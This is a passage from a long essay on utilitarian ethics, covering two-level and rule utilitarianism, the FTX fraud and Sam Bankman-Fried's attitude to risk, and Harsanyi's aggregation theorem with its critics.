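R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, developed the distinction between criterion and procedure into a general account of moral thinking in 1981. He imagined an archangel who knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself, and who can therefore apply the utilitarian criterion to every act. His opposite extreme is the "prole", a name borrowed from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who has every human weakness to a high degree and can only follow rules that others have taught him. Real people have some traits of both. They therefore need an intuitive level of thinking, at which they act on firm principles and feel guilty when they break them, and a critical level, at which they ask in a calm moment which principles to hold and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare's view is called two-level utilitarianism, and a person who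 lives by it would not normally even consider Dana's test.

Two-level utilitarians can sound like rule utilitarians, but the two disagree about what makes an act right. Suppose independent officials have examined Dana's proposal and the evidence now favours it. If the best rules for a society include a ban on secret tests, a rule utilitarian holds that the test is wrong, while a two-level utilitarian holds that it is right. The two-level utilitarian may add that Dana will probably refuse if she has the firm habits a good official needs, and that nobody should blame her for refusing.

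The exception for the drowning dictator illustrates the standard objection that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. Wherever breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it, the best rule would include an exception for such cases. With every such exception added, the rule requires whatever act has the best results. Brad Hooker answers this argument by counting the effort of getting people to accept a rule. A rule with too many exceptions can't be taught to children, and adults would abuse it, so the best code stays fairly short. This reply works, but it revives Smart's charge of rule worship, because Hooker's code will sometimes require an act that everyone can see is worse.

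Hooker also judges rules by how they would work in a society where nearly everybody accepts them. A rule against carrying weapons might work very well there but be deadly for a family that is the only one following it. Hooker deals with this by adding a rule that requires people to prevent disasters. A two-level utilitarian does not need this rule, because she asks which habits will do the most good in her own life, among people as they are.

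### What happened at FTX

The case of Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known test of these ideas. As a student he planned to work for animal welfare, until William MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by earning a great deal and giving it away. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. He assured FTX's customers that their deposits were safe while moving billions of dollars to Alameda, and he falsified records to hide the transfers. An appeals court said he used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", spending on real estate, political contributions and investments. The exchange collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

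A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. On appeal, he argued that the judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The court rejected this in June 2026, holding that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed he might return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). The petition was still pending on 23 October, with the government's response due on 16 November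 (YesPress, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed*, 2026).

Utilitarians have their own reason to want courts to ignore a defendant's belief that he would repay the money. Nearly everyone who gambles with a client's money expects to win it back, so a court that accepted this belief as a defence would excuse most of the people the law is meant to deter.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview for Conversations with Tyler recorded that January, Bankman-Fried agreed when the economist Tyler Cowen described him as "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian". At his trial Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he thought utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she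 had a motive to please the prosecutors. If her account is accurate, Bankman-Fried had heard the case for two-level utilitarianism and rejected it.

It is harder to tell whether the philosophy led Bankman-Fried to commit the fraud. After FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in an exchange of messages whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he replied that a lot of it had. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a post on a news site for philosophers, took this as an admission that his effective altruism was insincere. The philosopher Eden Lin replied in the comments that Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried of an earlier conversation in which he had denied that one should do unethical things for the greater good. On Lin's reading, the front was his professed respect for ordinary morality, and he may have been a sincere utilitarian throughout.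 Joseph Rachiele objected that the earlier conversation had been about whether to run a harmful business and give away the profits, and that nothing in the messages showed Bankman-Fried giving up the idea of a moral line. Lin's reading fits Ellison's testimony better, but the spending on real estate fits ordinary greed, and Bankman-Fried could easily have had both motives.

Whichever it was, what he did was wrong by the utilitarian criterion, given the evidence he had. He risked his customers' savings, his own future donations and the reputation of a movement whose other members were raising money honestly. The remaining question is whether his attitude to risk was also wrong by that criterion.

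### Double or nothing

Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, valuing a gamble on more well-being as highly as a certain gain with the same expected value. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that one should. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth, by creating another one elsewhere, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided that the two Earths could not affect each other, since otherwise people might have colonised the second planet anyway and the copy would add less. He was also willing to keep playing.

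Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and the chance that anything is left by 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

Ten rounds of the bet raise the expected value by about 22 per cent and leave one chance in 840 that anybody is alive. Cowen compared the bet to the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose expected winnings are infinite although nobody would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried answered that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". That is possible, though very unlikely, after ten rounds, but it is impossible if he never stops playing, because the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

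An endless game is also a problem for the formula itself. Wherever a player plans to stop, one more round would raise the expected value by 2 per cent, so no stopping point is best. But a player who follows the formula and always takes one more round is certain to lose everything.

In a game with a fixed number of rounds, a utilitarian who adds up well-being and multiplies by probability has to agree with Bankman-Fried if the odds really are 51 per cent, the second Earth is as good as the first, and nothing else is at stake. Given those assumptions he applied the theory correctly, so its defenders cannot dismiss his answer as naive, but they can change the theory. A utilitarian who averages well-being refuses even the first bet, because a second Earth like ours leaves the average unchanged. Others hold that extra people add less and less value, or give extra weight to the worst outcomes,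 or ignore very small probabilities. Avram Hiller, a philosopher commenting on the Daily Nous post, thought that utilitarians with power now need to decide which part of the classical view to give up, or accept that FTX was a good bet that turned out badly.

Outside the thought experiment, nobody knows that the odds are 51 per cent, and the error in most people's estimates is larger than such a small edge. If the odds are really 49 per cent, each round reduces the expected value by 2 per cent. Ten rounds reduce it by 18 per cent and leave almost no chance of survival.

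With money the answer changes for another reason, which is that each extra dollar tends to do less good than the last. At 51 per cent, doubling a fund at the risk of losing all of it is worthwhile only if twice the money does more than 1.96 times as much good. Money spent on oneself does far less than that. A person whose well-being rises with the logarithm of her wealth should stake only 2 per cent of it on such a bet. A small donor to a large cause can reasonably be almost neutral about risk, because her gift hardly affects how much good the cause can do with its next dollar. Bankman-Fried was no longer a small donor. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, which include work for the far future. When one man supplies so much of a movement's money, the best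 projects get funded first and his second billion does less good than his first. He told Cowen that he could see ways of spending billions a year extremely well, but also that people would have to find more of them.

Diminishing returns do not explain why he should not have robbed his customers. Judged by them alone, taking $50,000 from a comfortable trader and giving it to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 looks like an excellent exchange. The reasons against it are the things this calculation omits, such as the chance of discovery, the damage to trust, and the likelihood that a man who controls other people's money will overrate his own plans for it. The customers also had not agreed to any of the risk and would not have shared in any gains.

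Risk-neutral donors also make their own judgement harder to assess. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried said that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful and maybe the least successful. When many donors gamble this way, a few win spectacularly, and onlookers take them to be wise. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a good example to follow and withdrew the endorsement on 17 November 2022.

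### Whether "naive" is an excuse

Utilitarians said at once that Bankman-Fried had misapplied the theory. Eric Schliesser, a philosopher in Amsterdam, finds this reaction typical in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022). He argues that whenever utilitarian thinking has contributed to a disaster, its supporters blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong kind of utilitarianism, and never ask whether this way of thinking makes such disasters likely. His examples include coercive eugenics, the British imperialism that Mill defended, and economic policies gone wrong. He does not blame utilitarianism for the FTX fraud itself.

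The complaint would be much stronger if utilitarians had invented the distinction after 2022, but Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all drew it, and Mackie's list dates from 1985. One reader answered Schliesser that we call eugenics and empire disasters because they made so many people miserable, which is the utilitarian's own reason for condemning them. This reply defends the utilitarian standard of right action but does little to defend utilitarian practice, because Schliesser's point is that people who reason this way keep misjudging what will make others miserable. He is right that utilitarians should keep track of the consequences of their own theory.

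Calling a plan "naive" would be an excuse if people did it only after the plan had failed, so the word needs a test that people can apply beforehand. Dana's case supplies one. A plan is suspect if it harms people who have not agreed to it, if its author gains from it, or if it depends on keeping critics from finding out. The transfers from FTX met all three conditions on the day they began.

The evidence that such plans usually backfire is weaker than utilitarians tend to suggest. Chappell thinks that violating people's rights is practically guaranteed to have negative expected value. There is good evidence that planners are too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that nine in ten of 258 large transport projects cost more than forecast. In some cases, hidden harms have also far outweighed the intended gain. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld treatment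 from hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the course of syphilis. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that news of the study, by making black men distrust doctors, cut their life expectancy at 45 by up to a year and a half.

But the record is biased, because successful secret harms stay secret, and it also depends on which acts one counts together. Families who hid Jews from the Nazis were right to lie to the police. Their lies shifted no harm onto innocent people, so they arguably belong in a different class from Dana's test, but statistics cannot settle how to draw the classes, which takes moral judgement. No one has measured a figure like "one time in twenty". The argument does not need one that low, since anything under 71 per cent rules out Dana's test. Where the stakes are less lopsided, though, the argument needs more evidence than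 is available.

### A theory that people might do better not to believe

Critics can accept all this and still raise a different objection. Suppose that people who come to believe utilitarianism tend to become naive utilitarians and do more harm than they would have done with ordinary morals. Then, by the utilitarian standard, it would be better if they did not believe it. Philosophers call a theory with this implication self-effacing, and many think the implication shows that something is wrong with the theory.

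Whether belief in utilitarianism does more harm than good is an open empirical question. The harms include Bankman-Fried's fraud, and the benefits include the donations of the many people who read Peter Singer and gave a tenth of their income to malaria charities. The Daily Nous post adds that other moral theories also reach the public in crude forms, and that crusaders who killed unbelievers did not refute the view that morality consists of God's commands. By definition, utilitarianism never recommends a procedure that predictably does worse than some alternative, but the definition does not identify the best procedure or ensure that people attracted to the theory follow it.

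Utilitarianism might be true even if believing it made things worse. If a demon were going to torture everyone forever unless you let him brainwash you into false moral beliefs, almost any view on which consequences matter at all would imply that you should let him. So almost any such view implies, in some possible world, that you should not believe it. The demon's threat would make the view harmful to believe, but it wouldn't make the view false.

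People who reject this reply usually don't think of morality as a set of truths to discover. John Rawls held that citizens must all be able to know and openly accept the principles of justice, because the purpose of those principles is to let people justify themselves to one another. On this view, a principle that works only when most people don't know about it fails to serve its purpose. This objection will not persuade a utilitarian who thinks that moral truths hold whether or not they help people live together.

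Sidgwick accepted that it might be right to do in secret, or to recommend privately to a few, what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion too should stay fairly quiet. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher and influential modern critic of utilitarianism, called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, because an elite that knows the real theory manages a population that lives by simpler rules. Hare could reply that in his version the same person plays both roles at different times. Williams doubted that anyone can live like that, because they would have to see their own honesty as a useful device when reflecting and value it sincerely the rest of the time. This worry is close to his objection that utilitarianism alienates people from their friends and projects.

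Defending secrecy in principle also makes utilitarians' honest statements less credible. In his essay, Schliesser leaves it to others to judge how sincere MacAskill's outrage at the fraud was, given that utilitarians discuss whether they may deceive the public. So a utilitarian has reason to prefer rules that she can defend in public. She can hold, for instance, that torture might be justified to stop a nuclear bomb, and also that the law should imprison every torturer without exception. If millions of lives are really at stake, the torturer should be willing to go to prison, and one who isn't was probably less sure than he claimed.

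### Goodin's proposal: a philosophy for governments

Critics object that utilitarianism calculates coldly and takes no account of personal ties. The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that this may make it a poor guide to private life, but *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (Goodin, 1995) argues that the same features suit it to public officials. A health minister ought not to favour her friends, and she chooses among policies that will affect millions of strangers, about whom she knows averages and little else. Goodin first based the case on the special tasks and instruments of government. *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (Goodin, 2009) adds that people who serve in a public capacity take on responsibilities that come with the role.

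The economist John Quiggin has long agreed, and he set out a fuller view in *Care ethics for people, consequentialism for governments, deontology for judges* (Quiggin, November 2026). For private life he recommends the ethics of care, which the American philosopher Nel Noddings based on the relation between a person who cares and the person she cares for. Governments should choose policies by their consequences for everyone, and judges should apply the law even when breaking it would give a better result in the case before them. He thinks it is inhuman to ask a person to sacrifice her family's interests for a slightly greater benefit to distant strangers. He adds that in stock thought experiments against utilitarianism, we are usually face to face with someone and are asked to sacrifice him for a benefit that we have to take on faith.

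Quiggin traces the mistake to Sidgwick, who he says began the practice of guiding individual conduct by utilitarian calculation. This is only partly fair, because Sidgwick applied the criterion to private acts but did not want people to calculate before each one. A two-level utilitarian could accept nearly all of Quiggin's advice, and would say that parents, ministers and judges do the most good by following different procedures. Quiggin does not want a single standard to justify all three procedures. He thinks political morality grows out of care, as people extend their concern from neighbours to neighbours' neighbours and eventually to everyone, though he admits that he has not worked out the derivation.

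The harder objection is that governments make the naive utilitarian's mistakes on a larger scale. Governments caused most of the disasters that Schliesser lists, and the US government ran the Tuskegee study. Officials have their own interests, and governments can hide their errors for decades. Courts, elections and a free press partly offset this by providing the independent checks that Dana lacked when she acted alone. The case for consequentialism in government is therefore stronger for policies that officials adopt openly than for anything they do in secret.

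Bankman-Fried held no public office, but he spent enough to affect public policy, including on lobbying for pandemic preparedness. He therefore fits neither side of the division between persons and governments. An ethic of personal care would have given him little help in choosing between vaccine stockpiles and malaria nets. The impartial standard that suits a minister would have helped, but unlike a minister he had no auditor, opposition or electorate to correct his estimates.

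## The argument from impartial choice: Sidgwick, the veil of ignorance and Harsanyi's theorem

The utilitarian criterion needs an argument in its favour, and its founders said least about its most distinctive part, adding up good across people. Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad tendencies for everyone it affects, but he never explained why they should add these together. Mill argued that because each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all is good for all taken together. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), this hardly even states that good is a sum. Three later arguments that try to do better all start from impartiality, but each relies on a different premise.

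### Sidgwick's axioms

Henry Sidgwick went through the maxims of ordinary morality, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and found that each became vague or doubtful once he asked about exceptions. A few abstract principles survived. Two of them carry the argument for utilitarianism:

1. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one person's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to result in one of the cases.
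2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, as far as her efforts can reach, and not just at some part of it.

Sidgwick inferred that each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about. To reach classical utilitarianism, he also had to show that good consists in pleasant experience, and he argued for that separately.

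The inference has a gap, because a maximin theorist, who looks only to the worst-off person, can accept both axioms. She is impartial and aims at good in general as she understands it. Sidgwick assumed that good in general is the total of everyone's good. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) attributes the same assumption to Mill and R. M. Hare.

Sidgwick himself worried more about egoism. If an egoist claims that his happiness is good, and not merely good for him, Sidgwick can ask why an equal happiness in somebody else is any less good. But a careful egoist claims only that he has most reason to pursue his own happiness, and the axioms give him no reason to change his mind. Sidgwick thought this position reasonable, because the distinction between one individual and another seemed to him real and fundamental. He was left with two principles that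 both seemed self-evident but that conflict whenever doing his duty would make a person less happy overall. A God who rewarded virtue would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick found no independent proof that one exists. He ended the first edition of his book by calling the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure".

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have since tried to break the tie. They argue that natural selection would have made people feel that their own good matters specially whether or not it does, while it would hardly have produced equal concern for distant strangers, so only the egoist's intuition is suspect. However, natural selection also explains why people think their own pain is bad, and utilitarians need that belief. Any morality that sometimes asks people to make a real sacrifice faces the conflict with egoism, but the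 missing argument for adding is a problem only for utilitarians.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on game theory, offered one in 1953. He asked what someone would choose if she knew everything about two societies except which person in them she was going to be. In its finished form, his argument has three premises:

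1. One society is better than another if and only if a rational and sympathetic chooser would prefer it, given an equal chance of taking anyone's place.
2. A rational chooser maximises expected utility. She gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by its probability, and adds up the results.
3. When she imagines taking Ben's place, she takes on his tastes and other traits too, and so prefers whatever is better for Ben.

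If there are $n$ people, the chooser multiplies the utility of each place by $1/n$ and adds the results. She therefore prefers the society with the higher average utility, which also has the higher total if both societies have the same number of people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that many presentations omit the third premise, and that Harsanyi did not state it precisely until 1977. Without that premise, a chooser who loves steak might judge a vegetarian's life by how much steak was in it.

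John Rawls made a similar device famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His choosers stand behind a "veil of ignorance" and pick principles for society's basic institutions. They consider the position of a typical member of each social class, not of every individual. Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible because they can't estimate their chances of being in each position, some lives would be intolerable, and they care little for gains above a decent minimum. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) remarks that he barely acknowledged Harsanyi's earlier argument, although each man believed that everyone in such a position would agree on the rule he proposed.

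The invented figures below describe three societies of 100 people.

| Society | 99 people | The other person | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Rich | 50 | 34 | 49.8 | 34 |
| Cruel | 50 | −1,000 | 39.5 | −1,000 |

A chooser who protects the worst position picks the equal society over the rich one, even though 99 people each end up with 15 units less and one person gains a single unit. Harsanyi thought such a rule absurd. In 1975 he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome would have to stay in New York. Rawls could answer that he meant his rule for choosing the institutions of a whole society, not for job offers. That explains why the rule should be cautious,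 but not why it should ignore how much people give up for that caution.

Harsanyi's chooser also faces a difficulty, because she prefers the cruel society to the equal one. Harsanyi would reply that the figure of −1,000 for the worst life already reflects how much she dreads it. If she would refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk of that life in return for 15 more units, then its value on her scale must be below −1,450, and the formula ranks the equal society higher. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks her reckless, but it also means that the numbers depend on her attitude to risk.

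Rawls objected that assigning equal chances would require treating possibilities as equally likely merely because one knows nothing about them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this objection spurious, and it does seem to misunderstand why Harsanyi used equal chances. He stipulated that his chooser is equally likely to be anyone as a way of counting everyone equally, so she doesn't have to infer it from her ignorance. Rawls admitted that he described his own choosers' situation partly with the principles he thought just in mind.

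Other critics reject the veil altogether. The person at −1,000 never accepted a gamble, and he would get little comfort from hearing that he would have accepted one if he had not known who he was. Harsanyi's argument doesn't require that person's consent, because the veil only tests whether a judgement is impartial. But someone who believes in constraints may say that what we owe each other depends on facts the veil hides, such as who would be harming whom. Rawls objected that adding up people's welfare, with or without a veil, treats separate people as if they were parts of one person.

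### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument that does not need the veil of ignorance. He considered people who know who they are and face ordinary risks, and asked how the value of a risky policy for society must depend on its value for each of them. He wrote in terms of preferences, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in asking what is better for each person and what is better overall, which suits an argument about ethics.

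The premises are that each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, that the overall ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good for every individual. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. There are four axioms:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
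2. *Transitivity.* Rankings carry through a chain. If tea is at least as good for Ben as coffee, and coffee at least as good for him as water, then he does at least as well with tea as with water.
3. *Independence.* Mixing the same extra possibility into two prospects does not change which is better. If Ben prefers tea to coffee, he prefers a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake.
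4. *Continuity.* No outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. If Ben prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to death, there is some risk of death small enough to be worth taking for the extra dollar.

The last example sounds shocking, but people cross a road to get a better price.

Anyone whose ranking satisfies the axioms has a utility scale. If the best outcome for Ben has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, an outcome has a utility of 0.8 when getting it for certain is as good for him as an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. The utility of any prospect equals its expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

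The proof takes two steps, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present with pieces of fruit. Let $V(b,c)$ be the value for society of an outcome in which Ben has utility $b$ and Cora has utility $c$, with $V(0,0)=0$ and $V(1,1)=1$. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives $(b,c)$ on heads and $(0,0)$ on tails. The other gives $(b,0)$ on heads and $(0,c)$ on tails. Either way Ben has an even chance of $b$ or 0, and Cora has an even chance of $c$ or 0. Both people are indifferent, so society must be too, which means that

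$$\tfrac12 V(b,c) + \tfrac12 V(0,0) = \tfrac12 V(b,0) + \tfrac12 V(0,c)$$

and therefore $V(b,c) = V(b,0) + V(0,c)$.

The other step deals with one person at a time. By the definition of Ben's scale, having $b$ for certain is as good for him as a chance $b$ of his best outcome and otherwise his worst. If Cora stays at 0 throughout, she is indifferent, so society again agrees, and $V(b,0) = b \times V(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to Cora. Putting the steps together gives

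$$V(b,c) = b \times V(1,0) + c \times V(0,1).$$

The value for society is a weighted sum of the two utilities. If each weight is 0.5, an outcome that gives Ben 0.8 and Cora 0.3 has a value of 0.55. The same reasoning applies to any number of people.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ben can be combined with any outcome for Cora. Harsanyi relied on this without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. The gap matters little, because mathematicians have proved the theorem without the assumption, though the weights are then no longer unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also shows that if a decision maker only slightly violates the principle of following unanimous preferences, her ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

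The argument so far does not make the weights equal, or even positive. They become positive if a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody counts as better overall, a stronger principle known as ex ante Pareto (ex ante means judged before anyone knows how things turn out). Making them equal requires comparing Ben's well-being with Cora's and adding a principle of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If Ben's utility counted double, then on a common scale 10 for Ben and 5 for Cora would total 25, while 5 for Ben and 10 for Cora would total 20. With equal weights, both outcomes total 15, as impartiality requires.

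*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Harsanyi thought he needed no such extra principle. He believed that a person judging impartially already reasons as if she had an equal chance of being anyone, as she would behind the veil of ignorance. Either way, equality comes from a separate moral premise, and few people would object to it. Harsanyi also thought his results showed that someone who judges policies consistently and impartially acts as if she had compared gains to Ben with gains to Cora, whether or not a fact about the comparison exists. In the same way, someone who bets consistently acts as if she had assigned probabilities.

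### Giving priority to the worse off

The theorem matters most as an argument against formulas that people tend to find kinder than the utilitarian sum. Suppose a fair coin toss will give either Ben or Cora 16 units of well-being and the other none, while the alternative gives each of them 7 for certain. The toss gives each an expected 8 units, so assume for now that both prefer it.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected for each | Sum | Sum of square roots |
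|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | (16, 0) | (0, 16) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Certainty | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 7 | 14 | 5.29 |

A utilitarian adds up well-being and picks the coin, as Ben and Cora do. Someone who adds the square roots of well-being picks the certainty, against the wishes of both. Square roots rise quickly at first and then more slowly, so moving a person from 0 to 7 adds 2.65 to the total, while moving her from 7 to 16 adds only 1.35. This is an example of prioritarianism, which, unlike utilitarianism, gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is. Prioritarians would give the same extra weight to a badly off person who was the only one alive, because they do not value equality itself.

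A utilitarian can ask for whose sake the prioritarian overrides both people. The prioritarian's best answer is that she does it for the sake of whoever loses. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that if we know what we would choose with full information, we should choose that. Anyone who knew how the coin would land would be choosing between giving each person 7 and giving one person 16 and the other nothing. If 7 each is better in that choice, it is better whichever way the coin lands, so we can choose it without waiting for the result.

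A utilitarian can accept this reasoning and run it in the opposite direction. The coin toss is better than the certainty of (7, 7), because both people prefer it. However the coin lands, one person gets 16 and the other gets 0, and it doesn't matter who gets which. So (16, 0) must be better than (7, 7). This is a small argument for utilitarianism, and it shows what each position has to accept. A prioritarian has to reject a prospect that is better for everybody, while a utilitarian has to say that one person's 16 makes up for another's having nothing, a claim many people find harder to believe than any axiom.

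Some prioritarians try to avoid the choice by applying the square root to each person's expectation. The coin then scores $2\sqrt{8} = 5.66$, which beats the 5.29 for 7 each, as Ben and Cora wish. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, objects that this version fails when choices come one after another. In an invented sequel, the coin lands, Ben has 16 and Cora has nothing, and somebody now offers 6 each instead. The uncertainty has gone, so the prioritarian compares 4 with $2\sqrt{6} = 4.90$ and accepts. Both people end up with 6 when they could have had 7. If she had foreseen this, she would have taken the 7 each at the start, overriding their preference for the coin after all.

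### What the utilities measure

The coin example depends on Ben and Cora preferring the gamble, but a cautious person might not. If Ben values a prospect by the expected square root of his well-being, the coin is worth 2 to him and the certainty 2.65. If Cora values prospects the same way, Harsanyi's theorem implies that society should add the square roots of their well-being. That sum favours the worse off without overriding anyone's preferences.

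The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's argument, and John Weymark formalised the objection in 1991. Harsanyi proved that value for society is a sum of *utilities*, numbers that describe how people rank gambles. Utilitarians hold that it is a sum of *well-being*. Utility and well-being rank risk-free outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between outcomes may differ, just as numbers and their square roots have the same order but different gaps. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had not argued for utilitarianism unless he could show that the gaps are the same.

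Harsanyi seems never to have appreciated the strength of this objection. He replied that if society ought to maximise a sum of certain numbers, refusing to call those numbers people's welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests that the two men disagreed about what makes a quantity meaningful. Harsanyi wrote as if a measure of welfare had to rest on something observable, such as choices between gambles, whereas Sen thought that people could judge the size of gains and losses by introspection.

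She rejects both positions. Before the 1940s, she thinks, "well-being" had no exact meaning as a quantity. She compares it to the size of cubes. Everyone can see which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Harsanyi in effect chose a unit, as physicists did when relativity showed that the old word "mass" covered two quantities, and then proved that utilitarianism is true with this unit. On this view the objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup".

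Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other ways to choose a unit. Health economists ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century economist, counted the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Another method is to rank changes directly, asking for example whether going from 0 to 7 is a bigger improvement than going from 7 to 16. These methods may give different results, and each relies on an assumption. The health economists' method, for instance, assumes that an extra year is worth as much at the end of a long life as in the middle of a short one.

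Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but denies that it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation. Greaves's defence clears Harsanyi of a mistake but takes some of the content out of utilitarianism. If we are free to choose the unit of well-being, the theory is true partly by our choice of words. A utilitarian who measures well-being by people's preferences between gambles will also recommend a lot of redistribution among cautious people and much less among bold ones.

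Someone who thinks well-being does have a definite unit can still complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that the right attitude to gambles with one's own well-being is neutral, so that an even chance of doubling it or reducing it to zero is exactly as good as keeping it. Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and admits that it is implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer it some indirect support. They argue that, given the theorem and the principle of impartiality, everyone's utility must depend on well-being in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone. They suggest neutrality as the natural candidate because it is symmetrical, but admit that it is incredible that one attitude is correct for all. A critic could as easily conclude that people reasonably differ about risk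 and that one of the premises is false.

Sen's objection therefore shows that Harsanyi did not prove utilitarianism. His theorem still shows that if it is right to be neutral about risks to your own well-being, it is right to add up everyone's well-being, and if it is right to be cautious, it is right to give a matching priority to the worse off. *Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves, 2015) distinguishes prioritarians who apply priority to an independent measure of well-being from those who apply it to the utilities themselves. The first group can keep Harsanyi's premises if people are cautious to the right degree. The second group must give up at least one premise, because they add extra caution on behalf of people whose own caution the utilities already include.

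### Fair lotteries and doubtful axioms

Sen accepted the premises for the sake of argument. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) distinguishes his kind of criticism, which concerns what the theorem means, from criticism about fair distribution, which goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. In 1967 Diamond pointed out that the theorem gives no weight to the fairness of a lottery. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ben and Cora, who would benefit equally. Giving it to Ben is as good as giving it to Cora. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving Ben the kidney outright. Most people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Cora a chance. Worse, if Ben would gain very slightly more, the formula ranks giving him the kidney outright above tossing the coin.

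The usual reply is that a lottery has better effects in practice, because a hospital that picks favourites causes resentment and invites bribery. This is true, but in Diamond's example the effects are the same either way. Defenders of the axiom can also count unfairness as part of the outcome, so that "Ben gets the kidney after a fair toss" differs from "Ben gets it because the surgeon chose him". This saves the axiom, but if the unfairness is bad even when it makes Cora's life no worse, well-being is no longer the only thing that matters.

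A better reply comes from a puzzle that the economist Mark Machina discussed. Once the coin comes up for Ben, the surgeon is again choosing between giving him the kidney and tossing a coin, and her reason for tossing still seems to apply. If she keeps tossing for that reason, she never operates. Diamond's supporters answer that Cora has already had her chance, so the past makes a difference. That answer is sensible, and it denies independence, since the value of an outcome now depends on what might have happened instead.

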